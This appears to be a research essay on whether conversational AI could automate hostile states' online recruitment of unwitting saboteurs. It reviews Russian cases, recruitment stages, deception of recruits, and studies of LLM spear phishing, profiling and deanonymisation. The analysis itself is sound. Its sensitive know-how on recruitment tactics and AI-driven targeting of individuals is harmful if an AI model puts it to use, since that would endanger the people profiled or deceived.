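# Could conversational AI automate the recruitment of unwitting saboteurs by hostile states?

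## How states recruit saboteurs online, and the five stages of recruitment

Sabotage is deliberate damage to property or infrastructure for a political or military end. It is one of several ways a state can hurt a rival without open war. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also lists propaganda, cyberattacks, support for proxy forces and economic coercion. This kind of covert work used to fall mostly to trained intelligence officers and to spies they had cultivated over months or years. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have had to deal with a cheaper method, in which someone acting for a state uses a messaging app to contact a stranger they may never meet and offers money for a job, such as photographing a site, painting a slogan or setting a fire.

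The stranger who takes the job is a recruit, and whoever directs the recruit is a handler. A handler can be an intelligence officer or a paid go-between, and could in principle be software. States often reach recruits through an intermediary, usually a criminal or a volunteer. The press uses "disposable agents" or "low-level agents" for untrained people whom a handler hires remotely for one or a few acts and abandons if the police catch them. "Disposable recruit" is less confusing, because "agent" also means a kind of AI system. Many disposable recruits are also unwitting, meaning they don't know some material fact about the job, often who ordered it.

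A fire in east London had all of these parts. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that three people in their twenties set a warehouse alight on the night of 20 March 2024 and filmed it. One of the burned units held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. The video went to Dylan Earl, a young man who used the messaging app Telegram to communicate with Wagner, a Russian paramilitary organisation linked to the Kremlin. British investigators concluded that the three did not know they were working for Russia. Moscow denies running such operations.

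### The five stages

Intelligence services break the work of acquiring a human source into a sequence of steps, the recruitment cycle. Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, sets out the version that the agency's officers learn. Its stages are these:

- Spotting: finding people who might be able to meet a need that the service already has.
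- Assessment: working out whether a particular person has the necessary access, what moves them, where they are vulnerable and whether they are suitable at all.
- Development: building a relationship, while continuing to assess the person and seeing how they might respond to a first small task.
- Recruitment, in the narrow sense: the request itself, and the person's agreement to it.
- Handling: everything that follows, including training, instructions and reports back.

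Burkett lists a sixth step, in which an officer either passes the recruit to a colleague or ends contact. Treating this step as the end of handling makes little difference.

The cycle is slow because the classic recruit is valuable. A service that wants documents from inside a ministry has few candidates and must avoid frightening one off. In Burkett's account, the officer becomes the recruit's associate, then friend, then confidant, and keeps assessing them throughout. He writes that for every hour on the street, an officer spends many more writing up the last meeting, preparing for the next one, evaluating current cases and looking for new people. Estimates of what software could take over should include this desk work as well as the conversations.

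### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

CIA officers traditionally sum up the reasons for spying in the mnemonic MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Ideology covers people like Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years with no pay beyond her government salary. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion, often of someone who has made a mistake and fears the consequences. Ego includes vanity, an official's resentment at being passed over by superiors, and the wish for excitement, which Burkett says is rarer in practice than in films.

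Money has become a more important motive for spying over time. The CIA's wartime predecessor taught its recruiters, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. Of those active in the first 32 years of that period, 47 percent said they spied for money, compared with 74 percent of those exposed in the 1980s.

Burkett thinks the MICE framework is outdated. His main example is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make a single trade for $50,000. The KGB officer there paid him, made no threats, and talked at length about keeping him safe. Ames then wrote out the names of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Money explains why he first approached the Soviets, but not why he went on to give them so many names. Burkett adds that coerced people do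 the minimum and resent it, and that paying a committed spy like a hired worker can damage the relationship. He would replace MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof.

Burkett's criticism applies less to disposable recruits. It concerns people whom a service wants to keep productive for years, but a handler who needs someone to set one fire doesn't need long-term loyalty. A crude offer of cash, which Burkett considers a poor foundation for espionage, may be enough to recruit someone for arson.

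### Why Russia turned to disposable recruits

Russia had fewer of its own officers to send after it invaded Ukraine, because European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover on the continent. This estimate comes from the risk firm Dragonfly, as reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). Russian officers carried out 64 percent of the incidents in Dragonfly's records before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Their share fell partly because the total number of incidents has multiplied, and outsourced jobs make up most of the increase.

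Expulsion is probably only part of the explanation. The war in Ukraine also tied down the more capable parts of the Russian services, and outsourcing has its own advantages. *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and partner newsrooms, quotes a German security source who called low-level recruits "cheap, fast and safe" and said that long chains of middlemen make it hard to trace an order to any one service. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, saw the use of such recruits as a sign of desperation. He said that criminals work for cash and are neither reliable nor very professional, so the police can usually catch them. Both may be right, since a handler loses very little when a disposable recruit is caught.

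The best picture of who these people are comes from *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC. The two organisations identified 172 perpetrators, about 95 percent of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, and all but one of those with pro-Kremlin views also wanted payment. Forty-four had a criminal record, and eleven were under 18. Around half lived outside the country they attacked and travelled there for the job.

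ICCT sorts the recruits into five overlapping types: youngsters, settled members of diasporas from the former Soviet Union (the largest group), criminals and hooligans, believers, and travellers. Roughly nine in ten acted with at least one other person, and friends or old acquaintances often did the recruiting, which complicates the usual account of a lone stranger on an app. Some of the believers sought out the Russian services. ICCT includes Earl's group among them, whereas Sahuquillo says Wagner contacted Earl.

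### What the incident counts measure

No two datasets count the same thing, and the totals differ accordingly.

ICCT and GLOBSEC counted 151 physical operations from February 2022 to February 2026 that they could confidently attribute to Russia, including bombings, vandalism and the surveillance of a dissident. Requiring attribution keeps the count low. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone but rarely identified a culprit, and ICCT lists only fifteen incidents in Germany over the four years.

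In November 2026, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published the newest count of Russian sabotage in Europe. Sabotage rose 16 percent in the 12 months to September 2026 compared with the year before, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and incidents with explosive devices from four to 11. IISS describes the largest group of operatives as unskilled people whom Russia recruits in large numbers, often online. A second group is semi-skilled and increasingly uses explosives, and a third consists of Russian intelligence officers.

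The IISS dataset covers Russia-linked operations, including sabotage, reconnaissance and intimidation. The total number of incidents fell while sabotage rose, according to *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026), from the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the total. If 14 arson attacks were 16 percent of all incidents, and 11 explosive incidents were 12 percent, there were about 90 incidents that year, down from about 100. The newsletter also warns against comparing the new figures with those in IISS's narrower 2025 study.

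The Associated Press keeps an even broader list, which includes cyberattacks, propaganda and espionage. An early version, published in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in March 2025, had 59 incidents that Western officials had blamed on Russia, its proxies or Belarus. By December 2025 the list had grown to 145, according to Fox 21's *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*. The list is cumulative, so the increase may include older attacks that officials only later attributed to Russia, as well as new ones. *Sabotage, drones and airspace violations* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) presents a still broader map on behalf of 17 public broadcasters, which also includes drone incidents.

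The differences are clear in the counts for Poland. ICCT counts 31 incidents there over four years, while IISS counts 29 in a single year, 16 of which led to arrests. Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows how Russia has escalated sabotage attacks on NATO this year* that the conflict-monitoring group ACLED recorded at least 20 suspected sabotage attacks in 2026 up to early November. Each figure may well be accurate for what it covers.

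Recent numbers also tend to be too low. In December 2025 Small Wars Journal (2025) reported a "precipitous drop-off", with only four incidents in the first half of that year meeting the analyst Seth Jones's criteria for Russian sabotage. IISS also saw a decline at the time. Two months later ICCT added 41 incidents to its own dataset, of which 29 were older cases that had only just come to light, including eight from early 2025. Investigation and attribution take time, so a half-year with few recorded incidents may simply be one whose cases prosecutors have not finished. This makes it harder to detect the effect of a new technology in these data.

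All of these datasets track Russia, though other states also recruit online. Since 2024, Israeli authorities have announced a string of arrests of citizens who allegedly carried out paid tasks for Iranian handlers they had met on Telegram and similar services. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned that Chinese intelligence officers approach people on LinkedIn while posing as consultants or headhunters, though their aim is usually information rather than sabotage. ICCT suggests, only as a hypothesis, that Russia may have subcontracted some Scandinavian operations to Iran, which has links to a Swedish criminal network.

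### The "Privet Bot" account

ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence think tank, judges that the vast majority of online recruitment happens on Telegram. The OCCRP investigation shows in unusual detail how recruiters can approach people there. For about a year, an account named "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot" in Russian) advertised for people in Europe willing to act against Ukraine's allies. The advertisements ran at least eight times on Grey Zone, a Telegram channel associated with Wagner that had 550,000 subscribers, and also appeared on Facebook, the Russian network VKontakte and the gaming platform Steam. Some included footage of fires supposedly set by pro-Russian saboteurs, but the footage came from unrelated accidents.

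In July 2024 a reporter posed as "Valeri Ivanov", an invented 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who needed money. The journalists had prepared a family, a job and hobbies for him in case the recruiter probed. The reporter chose a language and a country from menus and received a welcome message, and then someone began to type. The recruiter asked only a few brisk questions about Ivanov's background before offering money for arson and even murder, and proposed a practice exercise first. They hardly discussed politics. When Ivanov asked for a specific target, the recruiter told him to suggest one, and the journalists ended the conversation.

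The exchange involved much less than the classic recruitment cycle. Candidates responded to advertisements, so the recruiter did not have to spot them. Assessment consisted of a few questions and a trial task, and there was almost no development. Indrek Kannik, who directs ICDS, called the method "trash fishing", which rarely catches anything but costs almost nothing. Because recruiters currently offer little more than curt messages and a list of prices, an AI system need not match a gifted case officer to change the economics of recruitment.

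Nobody has linked the account to a specific act of sabotage. But when the reporters showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies in Germany, Estonia, Austria and Latvia, four said it closely resembled cases they knew, and the fifth declined to comment on the account. This supports treating the conversation as typical of one kind of approach, though not of recruitment through friends, prisons or criminal networks.

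On Telegram, a "bot" is any account with some automated features, even if the only one is a menu for choosing a language. The bot's maker writes every menu option in advance, so it doesn't need a language model. OCCRP judged that "Privet Bot", which was recruiting in 2024, was mostly not automated and that a real person appeared to be writing its messages. The word "bot" in news reports and court documents is therefore not evidence for or against the use of AI. Neither is an ordinary-looking personal account, since a language model can write from one of those too.

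### Language models, AI agents and levels of automation

A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It can translate, summarise a long correspondence or keep up a persona without scripted answers. Conversational AI is a language model used for dialogue. Most people reach these models through a company's service, where the developer can look for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it.

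An AI agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a database or a messaging account. The model chooses a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats for as many steps as the goal takes, without a person prompting each one. Unlike a plain chatbot, which waits for the next message, an agent can look something up, write to someone, record the answer and decide when to write again. This makes a considerable difference to recruitment, because Burkett's case officer spent much of the day on work between meetings.

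Three levels of automation cover most cases. At the assisted level, a person does the stage with help from AI, as when a handler chats with a candidate and uses a model to translate. At the supervised level, the AI does the work and a person approves the key steps. For example, the model might hold the conversation while the handler decides whether to continue it. At the autonomous level, the AI does the whole stage alone. The levels describe who makes the decisions, not how good the results are, so an autonomous system can be worse at its task than a person with a translation tool. They apply to each stage separately, so an operation could fully automate spotting, supervise a model through the early conversations, and leave the request to a person.

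## What it means for a saboteur to be unwitting

The three people who set fire to the warehouse in east London knew they were committing arson, but not that the job came from Wagner. The two women who killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017 said they didn't know they were hurting anyone. The word "unwitting" covers both groups, though they have little in common. Four questions separate such cases:

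- Sponsor: does the recruit know who ultimately wants the act done?
- Purpose: does the recruit know what the act is for?
- Consequence: does the recruit know what it will cause, for example that a parcel will catch fire?
- Criminality: does the recruit know that it is a crime?

A recruit is unwitting if the answer to any one of these questions is no, so it helps to say which fact the recruit doesn't know. The answers also come in degrees. A recruit may believe something false that a handler told them, suspect the truth, or never have thought about the matter, and this can change during a job.

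The use of AI raises a fifth question, whether the recruit knows that the handler is a machine. It is independent of the other four. A person could knowingly take instructions from a chatbot without knowing who runs it, or knowingly work for Russia while wrongly believing that the handler is human.

### Recruits who say they did not know the consequence

Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on Kim's face. Both said they thought they were taking part in a television prank, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indonesian woman freed 2 years after killing*. If they were telling the truth, they knew none of the four things.

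The prank story may well be true, but no Malaysian court ruled on it after hearing the defence. In August 2018 the trial judge, Azmi Ariffin, ruled that there was a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to convict if the defence had no answer to it. He accepted at that stage that the women shared an intention to kill with four suspects who were still at large, but found too little evidence of a political assassination, Malaysiakini reported. The following March, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, which did not amount to an acquittal, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. Three weeks later they dropped the murder charge against Huong, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, according to Dawn's *Murder charge dropped against suspect in Kim brother's killing*.

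A similar claim is now before a court in Vilnius. In July 2024 someone sent four parcels from the city by courier, with incendiary devices hidden inside. Three caught fire, at Leipzig airport, near Warsaw and in Birmingham, and Polish security services intercepted the fourth, according to LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU’s parcel bomb plot* (2025). Prosecutors blame people linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Moscow denies involvement. The organisers divided the work among several people, according to the findings of a five-country investigation team reported in Riehle's *JIT Points to Suspected Russian Intelligence Role in Parcel Fires* (2026).

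One part of the chain ran through men who had served together on Soviet submarines. Andrei Baburov, a former officer in St Petersburg, said he passed on a request to have a package carried from Riga to Vilnius because his old commander had asked him to, according to Re:Baltica's *Russian Saboteurs Sent Exploding DHL Packages in Europe via Riga*. The wife of another former sailor told VSquare that friends commonly sent parcels between Russia and Europe this way. Vasilijus Kovačas, whose son is Baburov's godson, testified in May 2026 that he carried the parcel as an unpaid favour and did not know what was in it. All five defendants deny the charges, according to The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* (2026). Vakarų ekspresas' *Kaltinamasis padegamųjų DHL siuntų byloje* (2026) reported that a co-defendant, Daniilas Jencius, said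 in August that he did not know he was serving a terrorist group's aims.

These are claims by people facing terrorism charges. Lithuanian investigators suspect Baburov of organising sabotage, and the court was still hearing evidence in October. The cover story is at least ordinary, since many people would carry a parcel for a friend's relatives without opening it.

### Recruits who mistook the sponsor or the purpose

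Before the 2016 US presidential election, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on social media, hired real Americans to stage rallies. The Americans did not know they were communicating with Russians, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment. An indictment is an accusation, but reporters found some of the people involved. A Trump supporter in Florida named Miller told CNN (2018) that he agreed to build a cage on the back of his truck for one event. The group paid him between $500 and $1,000 for materials, and he spoke to its members by phone several times.

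This was political theatre, not sabotage. It is useful here because Miller understood the task and agreed with its apparent aim. The Russians needed to lie to him only about who they were. According to the indictment, the same organisation staged simultaneous rallies for and against the president-elect after the election, which suggests that it didn't care about either cause in the way the participants did.

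Telephone fraudsters have persuaded some people in Russia to commit arson in the belief that their own government had asked them to. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025), an investigation by an independent Russian outlet, counted 187 attacks of this kind, mostly arson, since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine: six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. The callers usually pose as bank staff or officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. They first take the victim's savings, then ask for help with a supposed secret operation to catch the thieves. Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old who set a fire at a military enlistment office in St Petersburg, went home expecting thanks and was surprised when the police came at two in the morning.

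It is unclear whether any state directs the callers. The FSB says they operate from Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024), and Russian prosecutors have claimed that organisations tied to Kyiv finance them. The Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls. Mediazona describes the Ukrainian call centres as large commercial fraud operations and says nobody has established who prompted them to turn to arson. The attacks are therefore good evidence of what a deceived person will do, but weaker evidence of how states recruit.

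The table compares what these recruits knew. It follows their own accounts, except in the London case, where it follows the British investigators.

| Recruits | Sponsor | Purpose | Consequence | Criminality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London arsonists | No | Unclear | Yes, a fire | Yes |
| Aisyah and Huong | No | No | No | No |
| Miller | No | Only the apparent one | Yes | His task was lawful |
| Kovačas | No | No | No | No |
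| Deceived Russian arsonists | No | No | Yes, a fire | Many thought the security services had approved it |

### Coercion, wilful blindness and not asking

A coerced recruit lacks freedom but may know everything about the task. In practice, recruiters often combine coercion with deception. Vladimir Vaitzel, from Russia's Sverdlovsk region, found the story he heard on the phone unconvincing and refused to set a fire. The supposed FSB officer then threatened his family, according to Mediazona, and Vaitzel later stood trial for arson.

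The Russian authorities describe the same mixture on a Telegram dating service called Leonardo Daivinchik, according to Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage*. The FSB says that since July 2025 police have detained 46 of the service's users, aged 12 to 22, who carried out arson and attacks on police officers under orders from Ukrainian intelligence. Investigators claim that people posing as young women befriended the teenagers, and that operatives posing as Russian officers then pressured them into crimes.

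Ukraine makes almost the same accusation against Russia. In *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’*, the Security Service of Ukraine says that Russian services pose as employers, volunteers and police officers, and use dating sites. It counts more than 300 Russian acts of sabotage and terrorism in Ukraine in 2026. Both governments are at war and have reason to blame the enemy for what their own citizens do. Russian court records confirm that people posing as officers have talked others into arson, but not that Ukrainian intelligence used the dating service.

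American courts consider a person wilfully blind if they believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Vyacheslav Chebanenko, a Ukrainian on trial in Warsaw over the 2024 parcels, comes close to wilful blindness by his own account. He says that a Russian friend, Yaroslav Mikhailov, paid him to carry massage pillows as instructed, and that he didn't suspect they contained explosives. He feared that they contained drugs, but when he asked, he accepted Mikhailov's word that they didn't. When Mikhailov told him to activate the pillows, he refused and grew more suspicious, but he still delivered them to a waiting car.

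But his story has changed. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian bomb plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders* (2026) reports that he first told investigators the trip was his own idea, and that he now says he agreed to some statements after being driven around with a bag over his head. LRT's investigation names him as the man who assembled the parcels. If his testimony is accurate, he was reassured at first, became strongly suspicious during the same job, and carried on anyway.

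Many paid recruits just don't ask who the sponsor is, though nobody has told them a false story and they aren't deliberately avoiding the truth. Two young men who admitted to arson in western Siberia told the court that they had done it for money and not for terrorism, according to The Moscow Times (2024). People like them know what they are doing, what damage it is likely to cause and that it is a crime. They may be unwitting about the sponsor, but nobody has tricked them into committing arson. Since ICCT found that money was the most important motive among Russia's recruits in Europe, they are probably more typical of disposable recruits than the women in Kuala Lumpur.

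### How courts treat missing knowledge

Not knowing the sponsor rarely helps a defendant charged with an ordinary crime such as arson, because the offence is the same whoever pays for it. Malaysian prosecutors did not need to show that North Korea had ordered Kim's death. The law professor Shad Saleem Faruqi told the Lowy Institute that the victim's family ties mattered only for establishing a motive. The sponsor matters much more when the offence is helping a foreign power. Even then, the law may not require actual knowledge. Britain's National Security Act 2023 also covers people who ought reasonably to have known that they were acting for a foreign power.

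A German case from August 2026 depended almost entirely on what the defendants knew. Three Ukrainians were involved in sending two packages from Germany to Ukraine containing GPS trackers and spare car parts, which are not obviously criminal things to send. The court in Stuttgart found that an unnamed Russian state body had ordered the shipments to look for opportunities for later sabotage. It convicted a 30-year-old who had organised the shipments at the request of an acquaintance in Russian-occupied Mariupol, and sentenced him to a year and three months, which he had already served in pre-trial detention. It acquitted the other two because there was too little evidence that they had knowingly joined a plot, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*.

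Russian courts have been far less receptive to claims of ignorance. Mediazona read 45 published verdicts against people whom phone fraudsters had talked into arson, and in every one the judge treated the act as intentional. Judges noted in 26 cases that someone had deceived the defendant, and in 23 they found that the defendant had colluded with the fraudsters. Eleven verdicts contain both findings. In a separate case about an attack on a polling station, the judge described a woman as unaware of her accomplice's criminal intent but fully aware that her own actions were criminal. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can know that an act is illegal and still be wrong about why someone wants it done.

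The charge affected the sentence more than the recruit's state of mind did. Of the 56 cases whose outcome Mediazona knew, 30 ended in suspended sentences. All five people convicted of terrorism went to prison, compared with eight of the other 51. Kurbanova, who thought she was helping to catch criminals, received ten years. Olga Morozova, a 77-year-old from Kaluga who did much the same thing after similar calls, received a one-year suspended sentence for attempted arson. One of the two paid arsonists in Siberia received 12 years, only two more than Kurbanova. Few lawyers in the arson cases argued psychological coercion, and judges rejected the argument twice and accepted it once.

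These verdicts are poor evidence of what the defendants knew. Thirty-nine of the 45 confessed in full, sometimes contradicting their own testimony, and 17 accepted a procedure in which the court does not examine the evidence. The bias can also run the other way, since a defendant who understood everything has a reason to claim ignorance. Any count of "unwitting saboteurs" that relies on what people say after their arrest is subject to both biases.

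### Less need for loyalty, more need for deception

A handler who tells a recruit everything needs someone who is willing to serve the sponsor, or at least doesn't mind doing so. The less the recruit knows, the less that willingness matters. Kovačas, if he is telling the truth, needed only to be willing to do a favour. The Russian arsonists are a more extreme example, since none of those convicted had a clear anti-war position and the character references in court often described them as patriots who supported the president. The callers could use their loyalty to Russia to get them to attack Russian enlistment offices, which no open approach on behalf of Ukraine would have achieved.

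It is hard to keep someone believing a false story until they have carried out the act. In the fraud cases, this took a great deal of work. One court found that an 82-year-old woman in Perm spoke to the callers 155 times in nine days. Several people usually worked on each victim, backed up their claims with forged documents and discouraged contact with anyone who might raise doubts. They sometimes succeeded even when a relative intervened. Elena Degtereva, a cleaner in Russia's Far East, pushed past her son as he told her that the callers were frauds.

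These cases also make deception look more reliable than it is, because the people who hung up were never prosecuted. Mediazona says most victims break off contact once they have lost their money. Nobody knows what proportion of calls lead to a fire.

How much a handler has to deceive a recruit depends on which fact the handler wants to hide. Hiding the sponsor from a paid arsonist may only require not mentioning it. OCCRP's undercover reporter met a recruiter who hardly discussed politics, and a recruit who never asks will not catch a handler in a lie. To hide the consequence or the criminality of an act, the handler has to tell a false story, and the task itself can make the recruit doubt it. Chebanenko says he carried the pillows readily enough but balked when Mikhailov told him to activate them. In the submarine veterans' case, the story took little effort to maintain because the men already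 trusted one another, an advantage that a stranger on an app doesn't have.

The deception also needs to last only as long as the recruit is useful. Tuaita Shamsudinova, who set a small fire at an enlistment office in Tver, soon realised that the caller had tricked her, and she tried to shame him. He replied that he was a scammer and that the police were already looking for her. A handler would lose years of work if a spy inside a ministry made the same discovery, but Shamsudinova had already set the fire the caller wanted.

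Paying people who don't ask questions takes little conversation, so automating it would save little labour beyond answering many candidates at once. Maintaining a false identity through 155 conversations is laborious, and a language model that could do it convincingly would save much of that work. Its operators would also have to hide that it was a machine. Someone who sets a fire for cash may not care, but Degtereva had to believe that she was speaking to an FSB officer.

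## Spotting and assessment of candidates

Spotting and assessing disposable recruits means finding people who might do a job and judging whether they would go through with it. Access matters much less than in classic espionage, since almost anyone can photograph a railway line. The pool of candidates is therefore enormous, but very few people in it would agree to take part.

### Adverts that bring in candidates

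An open job advert, like those for "Privet Bot", replaces much of the spotting because candidates come forward themselves. Anyone who replied had shown that they used Telegram, might want the money and were willing to write to a stranger about it.

According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Discord Recruitment Drive*, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, said on 23 November 2026 that Russian intelligence services had used more than 20 million disguised job listings since the start of the year on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Two other accounts of the statement are less specific. 24 Канал's *Россия вербует агентов в Европе через Discord* (2026) reports only that more than 20 million such adverts appeared on Discord. Коцюруба's *Легка робота за тисячі доларів* (2026) describes them as offers of supposedly easy and quick work. If that wording is closer to what HUR meant,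 the agency may have counted every advert of a certain kind, including ordinary scams, not only those it had traced to Russia.

None of the three reports includes HUR's method for counting the adverts or the number of people who replied. HUR said most of the adverts came from disposable accounts registered with phone numbers from India, Iran and the Middle East, but commercial spammers use disposable accounts too. To confirm that Russian intelligence is behind an advert, someone usually has to answer it or trace the account. HUR cannot have done that 20 million times, so it probably identified a pattern in a smaller sample and counted everything that matched.

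The number is large, at about 61,000 adverts a day, but not impossible. Discord (2026) reports that it disabled 47.8 million accounts for spam between March 2025 and March 2026. If each disposable account posted ten adverts before Discord removed it, two million accounts would be enough, or about 4 percent of that total. Copies could also inflate the count. Discord has no common feed across its communities, so an advertiser has to post the same text in each one, and a single advert pasted into 5,000 communities might count as 5,000.

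We can't tell from Discord's figures how many of the adverts were Russian, because the company has no enforcement category for recruitment by states. It could have filed such an advert under spam, illegal activities or deceptive practices. The last category includes financial scams, and Discord took action on about 3.1 million accounts under it.

The 20 million is therefore best read as a rough count of suspicious messages, and it does not measure recruits. Even if recruitment on Discord had led to all of the roughly 90 Russia-linked incidents in the IISS data for the year to September 2026, that would be one incident for about every 220,000 messages. Kannik's phrase "trash fishing" fits such a low yield well.

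People can also present themselves as candidates without realising it. Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait* that, according to the Security Service of Ukraine, Russian intelligence uses these pages to collect data on the people who subscribe. Subscribers haven't shown any interest in paid work or sabotage, so a handler learns less from a subscription than from a reply to an advert.

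Neither method needs a language model. Spammers automated mass posting long before these models existed. A model can translate the adverts and sort the replies, which saves some labour. It could make more difference where adverts don't help, such as when a state wants somebody who works at a particular site and hasn't replied to any.

### Compiling profiles and inferring facts

An early test with human subjects came from research on phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click on a link. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group received an ordinary scam email, and the second received one written by human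 experts. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent a personalized email without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct its research and text.

The ordinary scam got 12 percent of its recipients to click, compared with 54 percent for both the experts and the fully automated tool, and 56 percent for the tool with human help. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of the people it researched. For another 8 percent it found the right person but little information, and for 4 percent it described somebody else. The researchers also compiled four profiles by hand, which took about 23 minutes each. A fully automated email cost about four cents, including the research.

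These click rates are weak evidence for the power of profiling, though they are often cited as evidence for it. The experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and it worked as well as emails that the tool had tailored to each recipient. With about 25 people in a group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for tailoring. The participants had also given their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find. And a click takes a second and commits nobody to anything, so the study provides little evidence about who would agree to commit a crime. It does show that by 2024 software could research people quickly and cheaply, and current models probably make fewer mistakes.

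A profile of this kind mostly collects public information, but models can also infer facts that a person never stated. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can infer age, income and occupation by combining indirect cues from many ordinary posts. The system links each guess to the posts behind it. Removing those posts lowered its success rate substantially more than removing the same number at random, which suggests that the guesses rest on real evidence and not just on stereotypes about who uses a site. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that extracted personal attributes with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. According to *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), models that get someone's occupation or interests wrong usually choose a closely related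 category.

Performance on real accounts is less consistent. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of the field, notes that much of the research on semi-automated profiling used clean material selected for containing personal information, whereas real posts are noisy and often reveal nothing relevant. A person also had to decide in advance which attributes the model should look for.

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports two tests, one on 48 invented accounts on X and one on real accounts whose owners had described themselves in a survey. Accuracy varied markedly by model, attribute and dataset. When X had suspended an account, the models even guessed its owner's demographics from only a name and a picture. A handler who received a finished profile might not be able to tell such a guess from a well-supported inference.

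### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Progress has been more striking in deanonymisation, the linking of an anonymous account to a real person. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details, and asked an AI agent to identify each user. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent) and gave no name for most of the rest. Of the names it gave, 90 percent were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

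The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. The researchers judged that it got nine right, though they could not fully verify the matches.

In a larger test, a related system had to find a known person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When the researchers limited it to high-confidence answers, 99 percent of which were right, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent at the same standard.

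Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these were easy targets, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. The results also depend heavily on how much a person has written. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, the researchers split each user's posts into two sets and asked the system to match them. While keeping 90 percent of its answers right, the system matched 3 percent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who answers a job advert with two lines from a new account gives a model almost no text to match.

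The technique therefore seems more useful for choosing a valuable target than for checking a disposable recruit. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could use it to identify important employees and then build relationships with them online, much as in the classic recruitment cycle. They doubt that AI companies could reliably block this, because each step looks like ordinary searching or summarising.

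### Personality and willingness

A handler can't tell from a person's name, age and occupation whether they would set a fire. Studies of personality are more relevant to that question, but only loosely. Most compare a model's scores for a person with that person's own answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers usually report the match as a correlation, which is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

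*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could infer personality from transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Across the 518 people in the analysis, the models' scores never correlated above 0.27 with people's questionnaire scores, and the models agreed with people's descriptions of themselves little more often than chance. Yet when the researchers ran one of the models three times on the same transcripts, its scores hardly changed, so consistent scores are not evidence that a model is accurate.

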